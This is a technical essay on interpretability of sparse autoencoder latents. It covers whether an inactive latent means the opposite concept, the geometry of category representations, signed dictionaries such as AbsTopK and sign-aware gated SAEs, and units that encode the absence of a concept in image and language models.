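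English count nouns are the most favourable case for reading an inactive "plural" latent as "singular", but even there it matters which token is examined. If a model's tokeniser splits "octopuses" into "octop" and "uses", the latent may be inactive at "octop" because the ending that marks the plural comes after it. "Water" is not a count noun, and the number of "sheep" depends on context. Only some verb forms mark number. "Walks" takes a singular subject, whereas "walked" takes any subject, so an inactive "plural" latent at the verb in "the dogs walked" is not evidence of a single dog. Similarly, German t and d contrast in some positions but not in others.

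Suppose the subject of the biography is a man and the text mentions his mother. A latent that fires at every mention of a woman will fire at "mother", so a reader who only checks whether it fires somewhere in the biography will wrongly conclude that the subject is a woman. Whether the latent fires at "the chemist" is better evidence, provided the text has already made the chemist's gender clear. If the text gives only a surname, the reader and the model may not have enough information to determine the chemist's gender, and some people are neither men nor women.

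The volcano text mentions no woman, but it would be absurd to conclude that it is about men. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Square of Opposition* points out that modern logic counts both "all unicorns have horns" and "no unicorns have horns" as true, because there are no unicorns. Similarly, "everyone in this text is a man" and "everyone in this text is a woman" are both true of a text without people, and an inactive "female" latent is consistent with both.

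A report that a committee met on Tuesday and approved the minutes of its last meeting could have had a positive or negative tone, but it has neither. "Positive" and "negative" are contraries, and much ordinary text lies between them. Sentiment also comes in degrees, which adds problems that belong to the discussion of continuous concepts.

No single category covers everything that is not an animal, which includes volcanoes, contracts and Tuesdays. "Plant" may seem like the opposite of "animal" only to a reader who has already limited the domain to living things, and even there fungi and bacteria are neither. A latent for the broader domain can help. If an "organism" latent fires and an "animals" latent does not, it at least makes sense to ask what kind of organism it is.

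### Whether the network carries the distinction

The encoding premise can fail even when the text makes the answer clear. In the biography, the model may represent the chemist's gender at "he" but not at "1954", where gender hardly helps predict the next word. The model may also represent gender at one layer but not at a later one.

Sakata, Ito and colleagues tested whether four models represent category membership in their intermediate layers (*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, 2026). For a phrase such as "Tokyo is part of", they approximated the model's computation by a linear map from the activation vector at "Tokyo" to the later representation of "Japan". Running the map backwards gave a direction for each parent category. They then assigned each item to the parent whose direction had the largest dot product with the item's activation vector. For Llama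 3.1 8B, this method chose the right parent 75% of the time, averaged over places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics.

They then subtracted the direction of the true parent and added the direction of another to see whether the model's answer would change. In Llama 3.1 8B, the new parent became more probable than the old one in 56% of cases. In Qwen3 14B, the directions for organisms identified the parent with 80% accuracy, but the swap worked in only 12% of cases. The network can therefore encode a distinction that a linear method can read, even though changing it along the same directions rarely changes the output. A reader needs evidence that the model both encodes and uses the distinction before concluding from an inactive latent that the model is treating the chemist as a man.

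Sakata and colleagues kept only items that the model classified correctly when asked, so their results do not measure how often a model fails to encode a category. Their classification method also always returns some parent category, whereas an SAE can leave every relevant latent inactive. The method correctly placed the dolphin among the cetaceans, but at the next level it placed it among the fish.

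### Directions for contrasts, vectors for one-sided concepts

The difference between "male or female" and "animal or not" may also appear in the geometry of the network. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of this difference for the last step of a language model, where the model chooses the next token. Each token y in the vocabulary has a fixed unembedding vector g(y). The probability of y after a text x is proportional to exp(ℓ(x)·g(y)), where ℓ(x) is the model's final activation vector.

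Earlier work by some of the same researchers covered binary contrasts that pairs of words can express. "Man" and "woman" differ in the same way as "king" and "queen", so the difference between the vectors of the two words in each pair gives a direction for male versus female. "Is an animal" has no such pairs, because no word differs from "dog" only in not being an animal.

Park and colleagues looked for a vector v that represents "is an animal". Adding v to the activation vector ℓ(x) should make animal words more probable without changing the relative probabilities within the group of animal words, such as "dog" and "cat", or within the group of other words. The log-odds between two tokens y₁ and y₀ are ℓ(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)), where g(y) is the unembedding vector of token y, so adding v changes them by v·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)). This change must be zero for "dog" and "cat", so v has the same dot product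 with both of their unembedding vectors. The same argument gives one shared value for all animal words and one for all other words. With a suitable choice of origin, the value for other words is zero. The value for animal words then sets the length of v, so "animal" has a vector with a definite magnitude, whereas a contrast defined by word pairs has only a direction.

In this theory, non-members of a category sit at zero, and there is no negative pole. A contrast between two categories is the difference between their vectors. A category with several members, such as {mammal, bird, fish, reptile}, is a polytope, a solid shape with one corner at each member's vector.

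A three-dimensional example satisfies all of these conditions. The vectors are (1, 0, 0) for animal, (1, 1, 0) for mammal and (1, 0, 1) for bird, so the contrast from mammal to bird is (0, −1, 1). The table gives the dot products for four tokens.

| Token | Unembedding vector | animal | mammal | bird | mammal to bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 1, −1) | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| robin | (1, −1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
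| trout | (1, −1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| volcano | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bird column is zero for the dog, the trout and the volcano. The contrast column separates the dog from the other two, like the plus, minus and blank that phonologists use. If an SAE latent followed the contrast direction with a bias of zero, its pre-activations would be 2 for the robin, −2 for the dog, and 0 for the trout and the volcano, and ReLU would again set every value except the robin's to zero. One latent can represent both poles only in a dictionary that allows negative values. The animal column adds the missing domain check by separating the trout from the volcano.

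The mammal and bird vectors in the example have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because both contain the animal vector. Categories that exclude each other can therefore have vectors that point in broadly the same direction. Park and colleagues warn that this could make it hard for an SAE to separate latents for "animal", "mammal" and "bird". They suggest using the animal vector and difference vectors, such as mammal minus animal, which are perpendicular to it.

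To test the theory, Park and colleagues took categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. They kept the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary. For each category, they estimated a vector from 70% of its words and measured the other 30% along it. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words, the held-out members scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out members scored about 0. They obtained largely similar results with LLaMA-3-8B.

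The result for members is the informative one. Park and colleagues subtracted the average unembedding vector before estimating anything, so the average projection of random words was already zero along any direction. The zero for non-members partly reflects that choice of origin, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a discovery about how the model encodes absence.

Park and colleagues also calculated the effect of adding the contrast vector from plant to animal to the activation vector. This raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average. The log-odds between mammal and reptile words changed by only −0.06 on average, as the theory predicts, but the standard deviation was 1.2, so the odds shifted by a factor of three or more for many pairs of words.

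### The same geometry for nonsense

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applied Park and colleagues' code to categories that should not show this geometry. One set contained emotions, including joy and sadness, and another contained random lists, such as "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". The plots for both showed perpendicular vectors much like those for animals, and the random lists also formed polytopes. The post argues that the vectors for joy and sadness should point in opposing directions because the two emotions are opposites.

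Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues gave a fuller explanation in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. Before measuring angles, Park and colleagues apply a transformation called whitening, which rescales the unembedding vectors so that they vary equally in all directions. Suppose a vocabulary has only six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions, and whitening makes their vectors perpendicular with length one. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a on its own a "lant". The vector for "blegg" is the average of its three token vectors. (The post uses their sum, but the relation below holds only for the average.) The blegg vector's dot products with the lant vector and with itself are both 1/3. So lant minus blegg is perpendicular to blegg, just as mammal minus animal is perpendicular to animal, even though "blegg" and "lant" are made-up categories.

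Gemma-2B represents about 256,000 tokens as vectors in 2,048 dimensions, so whitening cannot make them all perpendicular. But random vectors in that many dimensions are already nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. Golechha and colleagues obtained similar pictures from random, untrained unembedding vectors.

Park replied in the comments on the first post that the plot for joy and sadness had never used an estimate of the joy vector, so it could not show how the two were related. When both vectors were estimated from the post's word lists, their cosine similarity was 0.22. Sadness had a cosine similarity of 0.68 with sadness minus joy, which is far from perpendicular. The critics reported a further argument from an email exchange, under *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. According to this argument, the theory gives no reason to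 expect opposing vectors, because some contexts make both joy words and sadness words more likely.

Park also agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines, and the published paper includes several. Replacing each category's parent with a random category gave cosine similarities far from zero, so high dimension alone does not explain the perpendicular pattern. The pattern persisted with shuffled vectors because every word in the child category also belonged to the parent, as token a does in the blegg example. To break this overlap, Park and colleagues estimated each category from its own random 70% of words. The pattern then disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones.

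These controls largely answer the objection for parent and child categories in WordNet, but they do less to answer it for the polytopes. There, Park argues that the contribution is defining vectors with a magnitude, and that in theory the words of each category should gather at its corner of the polytope. In practice the words are somewhat spread out. Random lists also form polytopes, so the shape alone is poor evidence that a model treats something as a category.

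Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found that words closer together in WordNet appear near each other in text more often, and that this association falls off roughly exponentially with distance in the hierarchy. From this pattern alone, they derived the main directions along which word vectors should vary, with broad splits first and finer ones later. They confirmed the prediction in word2vec, a much simpler system that learns word vectors from co-occurrence, and found the same pattern in Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors. The hierarchy in the geometry is therefore real, but a model doesn't need a special mechanism for hierarchies to produce it.

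Their derivation also shows where opposite signs come from. In a small hierarchy of organisms, one predicted direction gives birds and fish opposite signs. "Flower" is equally far from both in the hierarchy, so their contributions cancel and it gets zero. A broader direction gives animals a plus sign and plants a minus sign. The minus means "plant" only because Nava and Wyart limited the analysis to words for organisms before they looked for the direction.

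## Dictionaries whose values can be negative

A network could store opposites, such as male and female, at the two ends of one direction. An ordinary SAE needs two latents with opposite decoder directions to describe both ends, because its latents are never negative. Classical sparse coding, including Olshausen and Field's work on photographs, allows dictionary entries to have negative weights. Two recent SAE designs also allow negative values.

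### Three inputs along one axis

Let d be a unit vector, and take three activations whose components along d are +1, −1 and 0, measured from the SAE's origin.

| Position along d | Latent with direction d | Latent with direction −d | One signed latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both codes carry the same information and activate the same number of latents, but the signed code uses half as many dictionary entries and is easier to read. In the nonnegative code, when the latent for d is inactive, the activation could be at −1 or at 0, and a reader can tell which only by finding the latent for −d among thousands of others.

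A signed latent restores the phonologists' minus, but its third state, zero, can still have several causes. Suppose +1 stands for male and −1 for female. The latent could be zero at the surname of a chemist whose gender the text leaves open, because there is no evidence for either value. It would also be zero at "volcano", where gender doesn't apply. It could be zero for a woman if the activation were only −0.2 and the rule ignored values smaller than 0.5 in magnitude. And if the activation contained both features in equal amounts, they would cancel to zero.

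Negative values also need checking. In the dog dispute, interference gave the animals latent a pre-activation of −0.9 even though an animal was present. With the same encoder, a rule that allows negative outputs could give that latent a strongly negative value. Training with signed values would change the encoder but would not eliminate interference.

### Why two features come to share a line

A network that stores two features in opposite directions on one line loses both when they cancel. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues show when the benefit of this storage outweighs the loss. In the smallest model, a single neuron stores two features, and the output should reproduce both. The neuron holds Wx, where x lists the two feature values, and the output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b). With W = [1, −1] and b = 0, one feature pushes the neuron up and the other pushes it down. If x = (1, 0), the neuron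 holds 1 and the input to ReLU is (1, −1). ReLU replaces the −1 with 0, so the output is correct. The same happens for (0, 1). For (1, 1), the neuron holds 0, so the model outputs (0, 0) and loses both features.

Suppose each feature is present with probability q, independently of the other, at a strength drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and b is zero. Dropping one feature gives an average squared error of q/3. Storing both on one line gives q²/3, because errors arise only when both are present. At q = 0.1, sharing the line produces a tenth as much error as dropping a feature. Without ReLU, the −1 would cause an error whenever either feature occurred, and a linear model never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

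Two features that never occur together can share a line without interfering with each other, and in the toy models anticorrelated features do end up pointing in opposite directions. Some features that rarely occur together are opposites, such as "male" and "female" applied to a noun, but others are not, such as Python code and wedding speeches.

Co-occurrence shapes the geometry in another way when the data is more realistic. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) studies networks that encode which words occur in a stretch of internet text. These networks can arrange words that tend to occur together so that the interference between them helps the reconstruction, which forms clusters of related words.

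An SAE may miss one of two features that share a line. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy network that represented 22 features in eight dimensions, some of them in antipodal pairs, whose directions are exactly opposite. Researchers often count a feature as recovered if some latent's decoder direction lies close to the feature's line, whichever way it points. One latent can then count as recovering both features of a pair, although it fires for only one of them. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matched latents never fired when their feature was present.

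Bal also found that, in five antipodal pairs, deleting a latent's activation had no effect on a feature that the latent never fired for, but pushing the network along the latent's direction changed that feature strongly and specifically. The activation of such a latent is zero both when the opposite feature is present and when neither feature is.

### Antipodal pairs in trained dictionaries

In SAEs for language models, latents with nearly opposite directions are most common among those that fire very often. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) examined dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. For any two latents, they multiplied the cosine similarity of the encoder directions by that of the decoder directions. A latent's antipodality score is its highest product with any other latent. For two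 opposite latents, both similarities are near −1, so their product is near 1. Near-duplicates would also score close to 1, but the SAEs contained none.

Most latents that fired on over 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The trend also held in TopK SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2. The next section discusses a dictionary for the image model DINOv2 that also has antipodal pairs.

The dense latents seem to reflect the network rather than an accident of training. When Sun and colleagues removed the directions of the dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE, far fewer dense latents appeared. Removing the directions of as many ordinary latents did not have this effect. Some dense latents track quantities that have a value at every token, such as the distance from the start of the sentence or the model's uncertainty about the next token. If one latent of a pair that tracks such a quantity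 is inactive, the activation probably lies on the opposite side of the axis or near the middle, so these latents are unusually good candidates for interpreting inactivity as the opposite.

But the meaning of a latent's opposite direction can change from text to text. In one document, a latent from layer 12 fired on facts about a casino, and its antipodal partner fired on the search for a buyer. In another document, the same two latents separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one latent or the other while it continued a text, then asked a language model judge which latent's activating passages the continuation resembled. For this pair, the judge found 4% of cases unclear when the passages came from the same text and 71% when they came from other texts.

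The researchers suggest that such a pair marks which of the current topics is active, but they can't rule out an abstract meaning that holds across texts. Either way, a reader can infer little from one latent's general label about what its partner means in a given document.

### AbsTopK

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, argue that SAEs don't need non-negative values to be sparse. They look for the code z that minimises a general form of the SAE loss, with D as the decoder matrix and R as any penalty that favours sparse codes:

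½‖x − (Dz + b)‖² + λR(z)

Proximal gradient descent, a standard method for such problems, alternates between a step that reduces the reconstruction error and a step that reduces the penalty. From z = 0 with a step size of one, the first step gives u = Dᵀ(x − b), which has the same form as an SAE's pre-activations. The second step chooses the code v that minimises ½‖v − u‖² + λR(v).

Suppose R counts the active latents. Keeping a value uᵢ then adds λ to the objective, and setting it to zero adds uᵢ²/2, so keeping it gives a lower objective if its absolute value exceeds √(2λ). If the code must also be non-negative, the result is JumpReLU with a threshold of √(2λ). Penalizing the absolute values instead gives a shifted ReLU, and allowing at most k active latents gives TopK. In each derivation, non-negativity is an extra condition, separate from the one that makes the code sparse.

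AbsTopK is a variant of TopK that allows negative values. It keeps the k pre-activations with the largest absolute values, along with their signs, and sets the rest to zero. If k is 2 and the pre-activations are 0.9, 0.6, −0.8 and −0.1, TopK keeps 0.9 and 0.6, whereas AbsTopK keeps 0.9 and −0.8. The latent at 0.6 becomes zero because the one at −0.8 has a larger absolute value, so a zero under AbsTopK does not mean that the activation is near the middle of the axis.

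Zhu and colleagues trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. AbsTopK gave the lowest reconstruction error at most sparsity levels. Across six benchmark tasks and eight combinations of model and layer, it scored best in 40 of 48 comparisons, tied for best in one and lost seven.

Removing spurious correlations was one of the tasks on which AbsTopK led most consistently. In one version of the test, a classifier learns from biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, and researchers then delete latents to make it rely on profession alone. AbsTopK achieved between 18% and 35% of the possible improvement, compared with 14% to 27% for TopK. AbsTopK may lead because deleting one signed latent removes both ends of an axis.

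The paper also compares steering with AbsTopK against difference-in-means, which finds a direction by subtracting the average activation on examples without a concept from the average on examples with it. Difference-in-means needs labelled data, and earlier studies found that it steers models better than SAEs do. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, AbsTopK scored within one point of difference-in-means at all four layers tested, and it preserved the model's general knowledge at least as well.

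The evidence that one latent can represent two opposite concepts comes from a single case study. On sentences that differed only in the word "man" or "woman", one AbsTopK latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". This shows that such latents exist, but none of the benchmarks tests what positive and negative activations of a typical latent mean.

### A two-sided dead zone

The Sign-Aware Gated SAE lets the number of active latents vary from token to token. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, project the activation, measured from the SAE's origin, onto each latent's decoder direction to get a value t, and compute a gate value π = αt + β. The latent takes

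- a positive value if π is above δ⁺,
- a negative value if π is below −δ⁻,
- zero in the dead zone between them.

A separate formula sets the size of an active value, so the thresholds do not shrink it, as in JumpReLU.

With α = 1, β = 0 and both thresholds at 0.5, projections of 0.7 and −0.7 activate the latent with opposite signs, while 0.3 and −0.3 give zero. Training can also shift this dead zone. If β is −0.3, the latent is positive for projections above 0.8 and negative for those below −0.2, so it is harder to activate on the positive side. The latent is zero for projections from −0.2 to 0.8, and the middle of that range need not be neutral in meaning.

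In the trained SAEs, the median width of the dead zone was about 7 to 12 standard deviations of the gate value, depending on the model and layer output. On average, fewer than 0.1% of tokens had gate values within 0.05 standard deviations of a boundary. Few zeros therefore came from gate values very close to a boundary, but a feature with a dead zone this wide can still output zero when a weak signal is present.

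The argument for the design is about dictionary size. Suppose an ordinary SAE needs H latents, one per feature, and a fraction p of the features come in exactly opposite pairs. A signed dictionary needs one latent per pair, so its width is

H(1 − p/2)

If a fraction p = 0.2 of 10,000 features form pairs, there are 1,000 pairs, and 9,000 latents are enough. Each signed latent has three extra parameters. With 2,048-dimensional activations, the smaller dictionary saves more parameters than these add once p exceeds about 0.3%.

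The argument holds on synthetic data with 128 features, each an axis with two opposite ends. A signed SAE with 128 latents reconstructed the data almost exactly as well as a non-negative one with 256. A non-negative SAE with 128 latents captured the positive ends moderately well but largely missed the negative ones, which were less frequent. As in the antipodal pairs that Bal studied, an inactive latent in this smaller non-negative SAE could mean that the opposite end was present.

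Nobody knows the value of p in a real language model. Wieciech and colleagues instead measured the share of signed latents that fired often enough on both sides for a reliable estimate of each side's scale. They measured it in Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B at the output of an attention layer, the output of a feed-forward layer, and the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds to. The share ranged from 0.039 in SmolLM3-3B's residual stream to 0.767 at its feed-forward output.

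They warn that this share is neither a lower nor an upper bound on p, since one latent can hold two unrelated features. The AbsTopK SAEs they trained for comparison support the warning. In nine of the twelve configurations, essentially every latent fired with both positive and negative values, but it seems unlikely that nearly every feature of a language model has an opposite.

A signed SAE with 16,384 latents also explained either more variance in real activations than a non-negative SAE with 32,768, or nearly as much. This supports the width argument less than it seems, because many of the non-negative SAE's latents were dead. At Pythia-1B's feed-forward output, 74% of the non-negative SAE's latents never fired, which left about 8,600 working latents, compared with more than 16,000 in the signed SAE.

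### Whether the two sides are opposites

Wieciech and colleagues ran a blinded audit of 150 two-sided latents, 25 from each combination of model and place, to find out what the two sides mean. For each side of a latent, they collected 12 passages, eight with the strongest activations and four chosen at random from the rest. They highlighted the activating token and hid the strength and sign of the activation. Two language models independently described each side and then classified the relation between the sides as opposed, related but not opposed, unrelated, or impossible to determine.

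The judges agreed on a classification for 135 latents and called only two of them opposed. That is 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 4.7%. They found no opposition in a control set that paired sides from different latents at random. The shares they called unrelated were also much the same for every kind of pair:

| What the judges compared | Judged unrelated |
|---|---|
| Two sides of a sign-aware latent | 64% |
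| Sides of different latents, paired at random | 65% |
| Two sides of an AbsTopK latent | 59% |
| Two non-negative latents with nearly opposite directions | 63% |

The judges could recognise a clear opposition, since both correctly labelled all four clean examples in a calibration set. They were less reliable on ordinary material. Their agreement was moderate (0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and they saw a connection only 75% of the time when both sets of passages came from the same side of one latent. Only 36% of the two-sided latents had two sides that both judges could at least partly interpret, so the audit may have missed oppositions that are hard to put into words. Even if both latents with opposed sides are in that 36%, they make up only about 4% of it.

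One of the rare exceptions had plural nouns for concrete, countable things on one side and abstract plural nouns on the other. Another latent, from the examples selected without blinding, has two sides that a reader could not have guessed from each other. One side fires on text about Parent Revolution, an education-reform group, and the other on text about media owned by Rupert Murdoch.

The two sides had opposite effects on the model's output. Wieciech and colleagues set 146 of the latents to values from strongly negative to strongly positive and recorded how the log-probability of every possible next token changed. Their score is 1 if the two extremes have exactly opposite effects across the vocabulary and −1 if the effects have the same pattern. The average score was 0.83, with averages ranging from 0.52 to 0.97 across the six combinations of model and place. AbsTopK latents scored between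 0.83 and 0.99.

Pushing the model both ways along random directions gave scores between −0.35 and −0.49, because both pushes disrupted the model in similar ways. Pairs of non-negative latents with nearly opposite directions scored between −0.38 and −0.71. A signed latent can therefore steer the model both ways, unlike these pairs.

This score compares effects on tokens, and one token can become more likely as another becomes less likely without the two being opposite in meaning. If a positive push makes words about education reform more likely, a negative push makes them less likely and some other words more likely. Which other words become more likely depends on what else the network stores on that line.

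Training does not specifically favor pairing features with opposite meanings in one latent. Suppose two equally important features never occur together and have unit-length directions, with a cosine similarity c that is zero or negative. Wieciech and colleagues show that representing both along the best single line loses a fraction (1 + c)/2 of their squared length. The loss is zero if the directions are exactly opposite, a quarter at c = −0.5, and half if they are perpendicular. A signed latent therefore loses least when its features point in nearly opposite directions, but it may also combine features that don't when space is limited.

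The reverse of a direction can represent the opposite concept for a contrast pair such as "man" and "woman", but the audit suggests that this is a poor default assumption. A one-sided concept such as "is an animal" has no opposite, so the negative side of a signed "animals" latent could represent any feature that rarely occurs with animals. Each side needs its own label, based on the passages where that side fires.

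## Features that fire because something is missing

A network can also mark an absence with a positive value. For example, a unit could be active on text that mentions no animals and become less active once an animal appears. A latent that tracks this unit fires because animals are missing. This is different evidence from an "animals" latent at zero, which may only reflect a failure of the dictionary. The active latent suggests that the network computed something that depends on the absence, though a reader still has to find out what.

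### "A and not B"

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this an encoded absence. They define it by comparing two versions of an input x, one with a concept c and one without it. A unit encodes the absence of c in the context of x if

activation(x with c) < activation(x without c)

A unit that fires because a concept is missing needs a negative weight from an earlier unit that detects the concept. It also needs a source of positive input, because a ReLU unit with only negative inputs would always output zero. Suppose concept A supplies the positive input, concept B supplies the negative one, and each has strength 1 when present.

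| A | B | A − B | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | absent | 1 | 1 |
| present | present | 0 | 0 |
| absent | absent | 0 | 0 |
| absent | present | −1 | 0 |

A unit that computes "A and not B" is active only when A is present and B is absent. If it is at zero, either A is missing or B is present, and the zero does not distinguish these cases. If a constant positive bias replaces A, the unit fires on every input that lacks B.

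Insect vision also has this arrangement. The Hassenstein–Reichardt detector, a 1950s model of motion detection, subtracts the response to motion in one direction from the response to motion in the other. In fruit flies, some neurons are excited by rightward motion and inhibited by leftward motion. An approaching predator grows in the fly's field of view, so it produces motion in several directions at once. The subtraction helps the fly tell a predator from something simply moving right.

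A unit can also meet the definition when, unlike in this design, the network makes no use of the absence. In the dog dispute, the animal feature alone, at a strength of 0.5, would have given the animals latent an activation of 0.3, but adding the law feature reduced it to zero. By the definition, the animals latent encodes the absence of law in that context, even though the drop came from interference between two directions.

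### Why the usual explanations leave B out

Researchers commonly explain a unit in an image model in one of two ways. Attribution methods estimate how much each part of an image raised or lowered the unit's activation. Feature visualisation looks for the images or patches that activate the unit most. For a unit that computes "A and not B", both methods find A. They miss B because B does not appear in the images that activate the unit strongly. Labels for SAE latents miss B for the same reason when they are based on the passages that activate the latent most.

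Hesse and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a small network whose weights they set by hand. The network takes two video frames and detects rightward and leftward motion. One output subtracts leftward from rightward motion, and the other averages the two. For the subtracting output, standard attribution and the most activating patch both showed only rightward motion.

Their two remedies reuse the standard methods on different inputs. The first, non-target attribution, explains one class's score on images of other classes, where the missing concept is likely to appear. In the motion network, they explained the "rightward only" output on a video with motion in both directions, and the leftward motion received a negative attribution. The second searches for the input that *minimises* the unit's value before the activation function. For the same output, the least activating patch showed leftward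 motion.

They also trained a tiny network to decide whether an image contains a green pixel among 8 to 12 pixels of other colours. The "no green" output learned a positive weight from a channel for red and blue and a negative weight from a channel for green, as in the construction above. The "green" output learned the opposite weights, so red pixels lowered it even though they carried no information about the correct answer. Training can thus produce encoded absences that don't help with the task.

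### Absences in ImageNet models

Hesse and colleagues looked for encoded absences in realistic networks, using three models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each unit in the last layer before the classifier, they collected the 100 images that activated it most. They then pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each image and measured the unit's average activation again.

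| Model | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

In VGG19 and ResNet-50, the least activating patches suppressed the units far more than random patches did. The ViT row uses a different measure, the lowest value at any position in the image, so its numbers can't be compared with the others. The difference from random patches was statistically significant for all 512 units in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in ViT-B/16.

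Those shares are less surprising than they look, because nearly any unit with some negative weights will have patches that lower its activation, and the definition doesn't require those patches to have a common meaning. For two of the ResNet-50 units that Hesse and colleagues examined closely, the eight least activating patches showed several different things.

Some units that support one class are suppressed by signs of a closely related class. For example, a unit that responds to features of Border collies is suppressed by features of Leonbergers, another dog breed. Hesse and colleagues saw this pattern repeatedly, and suggest that encoded absences help with fine distinctions, where ruling out the nearest alternative is informative. The evidence is qualitative, and they chose the illustrated patches by hand.

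In a further experiment, researchers found the most important unit for each image that ResNet-50 classified correctly, and pasted that unit's eight least activating patches along the image's border. The model's answer changed for 84% of images, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch that shows a different animal also adds evidence for that animal. When the researchers prevented every unit from rising above its original value, so that the patches could only suppress units, the answer changed for 8.2% of images, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Suppression alone has a measurable effect, but it accounts for only a small part of the 84%.

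### When a model relies on an absence

Encoded absences can also carry a bias that standard corrections miss. In ISIC, a dataset of skin lesions, photographs of benign lesions often contain colourful patches. A model trained on this dataset may learn that a patch means "benign", and may also learn that the lack of one means "malignant".

Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this bias by adding a patch to every benign training image and no malignant ones. The usual correction penalises the model during training if the patch contributes to the "benign" score. Their extended version also penalises the model if the patch contributes, positively or negatively, to the "malignant" score. They tested the models on images without patches and on images where only the malignant lesions had them.

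| Training on the biased images | Accuracy without patches | Accuracy with patches on malignant lesions only |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51% | 2% |
| Penalty on the "benign" score | 77% | 41% |
| Penalty on both scores | 81% | 59% |

A model trained on unbiased images also reached 81% on the images without patches, so Hesse and colleagues conclude that the extended penalty removes the bias. However, some of it seems to remain. The last column shows that the model with both penalties recognised only 43% of malignant lesions that had a patch, though this is much better than the 17% it recognised with the usual correction.

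### "The object exists, but not here"

An SAE latent can depend on something being present in one part of an image and absent from another. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. DINOv2 divides an image into small squares and computes an activation vector, again called a token, for each one. Their SAE has 32,000 latents, and about eight are active per token.

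Fel and colleagues ranked the latents by how much each contributes to a simple classifier that reads DINOv2's activations. For several classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important latents fired across much of the image but not on the animal. They call these "Elsewhere" concepts.

A latent that fires everywhere in an image except on the animal looks like a background detector, but it stops firing if the animal is removed. To check what the latent depends on, researchers masked random parts of the image and recorded its activation, using 8,000 runs of the model for each explanation. For each part of the image, they then averaged the activation over the runs in which that part was visible. The animal was the most important region, even though the latent doesn't fire on it.

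| Image | Token | "Elsewhere" latent for rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| rabbit on grass | on the rabbit | zero |
| rabbit on grass | on the grass | active |
| grass only | on the grass | zero |

This latent is active when the image contains a rabbit, but not at the current token. It would be wrong to conclude from its activity that the image contains no rabbit, or that the latent represents grass. A zero is harder to interpret, because the latent is inactive both at a rabbit's tokens and throughout an image with no rabbit. In terms of the earlier construction, A is "there is a rabbit somewhere in this image" and B is "there is a rabbit at this token". Adding a rabbit can therefore raise or lower the latent's activation at a token, depending on where the rabbit goes.

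Fel and colleagues suggest that this arrangement exists because the classifier averages the vectors for all parts of the image, which makes information about the rabbit useful even on background tokens. That information could also remain available if something hid part of the animal. They did not test this explanation directly. The masking experiment shows that the latent fires only when the animal is somewhere in the image. The claim that an animal suppresses the latent at its own location rests on maps of where the latent fires, and pasting a rabbit over some of the grass would test it more directly.

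The same dictionary contains a small number of antipodal pairs, some of which do seem to be opposites. Examples include white and black shirts, and vertical and horizontal lines. These are selected examples, so they don't contradict the blinded audit in which Wieciech and colleagues found that opposition was rare. They do show another way to meet the definition of encoded absence. If a black shirt pushes the activation away from the "white shirt" direction, that direction encodes the absence of black shirts, at least in part. (Fel and colleagues also propose that concepts are regions instead of directions, which bears more on continuous concepts.)

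### Names a model does not recognise

In language models, the clearest candidates are latents that fire when the model lacks knowledge about something. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They then compared how often each latent fired at the last token of known and unknown entities' names.

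They kept the latents that best separated the two groups across all four entity types, excluding any that fired on more than 2% of random tokens so that the result would be specific to names. One latent fired on names such as "LeBron James", and another on names such as "Wilson Brown", an invented player. The second also fired on "Michael Joordan" and the film title "20 Angry Men", which each differ only slightly from something the model knows.

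| Token | Known-entity latent | Unknown-entity latent |
|---|---|---|
| end of "LeBron James" | active | zero |
| end of "Wilson Brown" | zero | active |
| "walked" | zero | zero |

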